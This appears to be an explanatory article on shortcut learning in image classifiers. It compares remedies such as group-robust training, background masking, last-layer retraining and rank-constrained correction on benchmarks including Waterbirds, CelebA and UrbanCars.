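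The group-robust objective is not enough on its own, because a large network can memorise every training image, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so no worst group to correct. With standard settings, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered it to 21.3% under ordinary training, presumably because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and relied on the common pattern.

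Models also generalise less well on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The next table gives their results after a wider search for good settings.

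| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group-robust | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Upweighting accounts for most of the gain. It makes the background uninformative, since each type of bird then appears equally often on land and water, but it also makes the two classes equally common. These results therefore combine the effects of background predictivity and class size. The three versions of Waterbirds separate these effects better.

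### Hiding the background

Kirichenko and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing the background with plain grey in the training images, the test images or both. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested with scenery | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery, 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Hiding the background at test time helped a lot, with no change to the network. The network could already recognise the birds, but the background had been causing errors. Hiding the background only during training hardly helped. From images with the background greyed out, a network can't learn to associate water with waterbirds or to ignore water.

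The 75.2% also suggests that low worst-group accuracy is not always due to a learned shortcut. Scenery and label were uncorrelated in this network's bird training, yet its worst-group accuracy was almost as low as that of the network trained on the shortcut. Unfamiliar scenery probably disturbed its output, much as unfamiliar objects may have disturbed the robot policies.

Like the strongest of Hermann and colleagues' manipulations, grey backgrounds change predictivity as well as availability. They also require an outline of every bird.

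Other methods use the network itself to choose which parts of an image to hide. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched each training image for regions whose removal pushed the prediction towards a similar class, such as from goose to coot. They filled those regions with a blurred version of the image, its coarse detail or an average colour, then trained on both the original and altered images with the same label. With CLIP, they report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings.

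This method needs no group labels and doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. However, it hides whatever the network depends on, whether that is the goose's head or the pond. The gains suggest that the network learned to use more cues, but they don't show that it relied less on shortcuts.

### Suppressing regions in a finished model

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, changed the signals inside the network without changing its trained weights. They began with three models: the one under investigation, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the shortcut attribute, such as the background. For each image, they mapped the regions that influenced each model's output.

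Where the first model agreed with the attribute model in ways that the balanced model didn't explain, they treated the region as shortcut evidence. Where it agreed with the balanced model in ways that the attribute model didn't explain, they treated the region as task evidence. They then averaged these maps over images with similar patterns and multiplied the network's internal values at each location i by

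γ_i = (1 − s_i) · (1 + t_i)

where s_i and t_i are the strengths of the shortcut and task evidence, from 0 to 1. A region with s = 0.5 and t = 0.2 keeps 60% of its original strength. The researchers could recalculate the maps after each change and suppress what shortcut evidence remained.

The table gives the gap between the best and worst groups, rather than worst-group accuracy, for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on bird images and on chest X-rays from CheXpert. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was the patient's sex.

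| Intervention | Birds, gap (points) | Birds, accuracy | X-rays, gap (points) | X-rays, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 81.4% | 36.9 | 79.8% |
| One round | 31.9 | 85.1% | 24.1 | 83.0% |
| Five rounds | 23.9 | 85.9% | 16.6 | 79.4% |

Suppressing randomly shuffled locations widened the gap on the birds by 7.1 points, so the choice of location matters. Since the weights stayed fixed, this is good evidence about what the finished network uses, but it doesn't explain why training led the network to use it.

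Masking the image itself worked less well. When Achara and colleagues hid the eighth of each bird picture that contained the most shortcut evidence, the gap hardly changed. Hiding the eighth that contained the most task evidence widened the gap by 40 points. A bird occupies a compact area, but masking an eighth of a picture leaves most of the background visible.

Using the method as a remedy requires a balanced model, and anyone who can train one could simply use it instead. The balanced model's gaps were only 6 points on the birds and 10 on the X-rays. The accuracies above also come from test sets with equal groups, so they don't measure how much suppression would reduce accuracy where the correlation still holds.

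### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers that earlier layers compute from the image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that changing these weights can be enough to change what the classifier relies on. They trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set of images with groups of equal size. They selected these images at random from the validation data ten times, fitted the layer each time, and averaged the weights.

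On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The method needs group labels only for the validation images and takes minutes.

Replacing the last layer works because it can reduce the background's effect on the score. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background. Suppose a duck adds 2 points to "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as a landbird. If a new last layer halves the background's contribution, the total is +0.5 and the classification is correct, although the earlier layers compute the same numbers as before.

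Availability covers both extracting a feature and using it. In these networks, the last layer already received information about the bird, but ordinary training gave it too little weight to decide the difficult cases, so extraction was not the main obstacle. An explanation of the shortcut therefore has to account for the weights, which theories about margins and gradient starvation are meant to explain.

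However, whether the original last layer gave the bird too little weight depends on the data used to judge it. The network trained with 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% on grey backgrounds, so for its harder class the bird was about as reliable a guide as the background. An optimal classifier that recognised birds this well would use both. Average accuracy fell after retraining, which also suggests that the background was useful, though the small retraining set may explain some of the fall. The new last layer suits data in which backgrounds are uninformative, but its success there doesn't show that the old one was wrong for the training data.

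ImageNet pretraining could also have supplied the bird features. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on pictures like Shah and colleagues', which join an easy digit to a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer still recovered the harder feature well if the harder images were clothes or other digits, but not if they were photographs of cars and trucks. So Shah and colleagues' result may be an extreme case.

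Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that a new classifier using features from every layer does significantly better on several benchmarks. Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on reliance on texture. Fitting a new last layer on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles raised a ResNet-50's shape score from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%.

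### A correction learned from mistakes

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tried to correct the last layer without group labels. They trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to find its weaknesses. Each of these images received a weight proportional to

e^(γ(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 3 (an invented value), an image with p = 0.1 counts about 14 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

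They then found the few directions in which the network's internal numbers varied most across the weighted images. The network's scores f(x) receive a correction that can use only those directions:

f_new(x) = f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x)

Here e(x) is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, V contains the chosen directions, and A is the only part the method learns. Restricting the correction to these directions keeps it from disturbing the rest of the classifier. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% with the restriction.

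| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 95.0% |
| Balanced classes, new last layer | 76.3% | 89.2% | 69.6% | 94.1% |
| Rank-constrained correction | 90.1% | 93.7% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The correction comes within a few points of what last-layer retraining achieved with group labels. The rise in average accuracy on Waterbirds is probably less impressive than it looks. Ordinary training averages 84.1% here, compared with about 97% in the older papers, which suggests that the average here gives the uncommon groups much more weight than they have in the training data. On CheXpert, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%.

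The second row helps separate the effect of the gender shortcut on CelebA from the effect of having few blond examples. When the classes are equally common, gender becomes a better predictor of hair colour, correct on its own in about 71% of cases instead of 55%. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 12 points, so the scarcity of blond examples probably caused a substantial part of the low worst-group accuracy.

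The newer studies still mostly use old architectures. Gourabathina and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images, as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019, so the newer results show progress in the correction method but provide little evidence about the largest current encoders.

### Tuning with group labels

Methods presented as not needing group labels often use them to choose their settings. One example is *Just Train Twice*, which trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its published worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues reran it and chose the settings without group labels, it reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, where it did worse than ordinary training. Differences in implementation may explain some of the drop, but the lack of group labels evidently contributed.

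Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has validation images with group labels should use them to train the last layer, not just to choose settings. Gourabathina and colleagues choose settings by the accuracy on whichever class has the lower accuracy, so they need class labels but not group labels.

Even this can let in information about groups. Kirichenko and colleagues note that research on group robustness relies on validation sets with many images from the uncommon groups. If a large share of the validation waterbirds are on land, a network that relies on the background will have noticeably low overall accuracy on waterbirds. In a random sample of the training data, only 5% of waterbirds would be on land, so missing all of them would lower accuracy on waterbirds by just 5 points. A developer with an ordinary validation set should expect smaller gains than the benchmark results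 suggest.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, which is known in advance. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduced UrbanCars to test what happens when a dataset has two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell city types, such as sedans, from country types, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of training images, independently of each other.

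The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both point to the wrong answer, compared with accuracy on images distributed as in training.

| Training method | Accuracy, as in training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
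| Group-robust, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-robust, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer, both labels | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Correcting for one cue at least doubled the damage from the other. This makes sense, because balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as predictive as before. The correction would have looked successful on a benchmark that tested only the background. The last row also limits the claim that networks learn the core feature and merely underweight it. With two shortcuts, training a new last layer still left a 45-point drop, even with labels for both.

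The test set has only 500 images in eight groups, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance. The changes from group-robust training are much larger.

The same paper's ImageNet results are weaker evidence. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding one to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models trained on hundreds of millions of images or more lost only 4 to 5 points. Several methods meant to reduce reliance on texture or background appeared to increase reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a single image changes carton accuracy by 2 points, and some of the reported increases are no larger than that.

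The researchers' remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as those with swapped backgrounds or objects. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and combines the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on images distributed as in training. The method needs no shortcut labels, but its developers have to know which kinds of shortcut to simulate, and the tests used those same kinds.

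### When the background is worth keeping

Removing a shortcut makes a classifier less accurate wherever the correlation still holds. The Waterbirds results from retraining the last layer can be used to estimate roughly when the change improves overall accuracy. If the ordinary network classifies 75% of incongruent images correctly and the retrained one 93%, their average accuracies imply that they classify about 99% and 94% of congruent images correctly, respectively. The retrained network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 22% of the images it classifies are incongruent, compared with 5% in the training data.

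Overall accuracy may be the wrong goal. If missing a waterbird on land is much worse than other errors, or if the incongruent cases are patients without a chest drain, the retrained network could be preferable at 5% or less.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested an intermediate option by fitting a new last layer for the nine broad ImageNet classes on a mixture of ordinary photographs and objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The classifier did better on unusual backgrounds and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background is useful evidence. A developer can adjust the mixture to match the conditions expected in use.

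### When nobody knows the shortcut

Automatic methods look for shortcuts in the network's mistakes or in the order in which it learns. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (2022) proposes identifying which candidate shortcuts are relevant, then using them to build a more robust model. Just Train Twice treats early mistakes as a sign that an image contradicts a shortcut.

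On UrbanCars, using a network's early mistakes to reduce its reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using mistakes from the first pass reduced the accuracy drop from a wrong background to 8.1 points but raised the drop from a wrong object to 13.3. Using mistakes from the second pass raised the background drop to 23.3 points and reduced the object drop to 5.3. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* also cites a theoretical result that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without some assumption about them.

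The best starting point for a practitioner is therefore a set of labelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. Someone who knows the subject should look through the classifier's mistakes, as the radiologist did who noticed the missing chest drains. If the mistakes suggest a cue, editing only that cue in a few dozen images will show whether the predictions change with it. If they do, fitting a new last layer on a modest number of images with and without the cue is a first remedy that takes little compute. Repeating the edits afterwards for other plausible cues can show whether the network has switched to one of them.

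If no suspected shortcut is found, balancing the classes or applying a rank-constrained correction may still help the worst-performing groups. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that their correction can't recover a feature that the network failed to encode, and that it can treat mislabelled images as a neglected group. The correction also needs some examples of the failure. A fifth of the Waterbirds training data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and a hospital's archive may contain no examples of the patients its classifier will misclassify.
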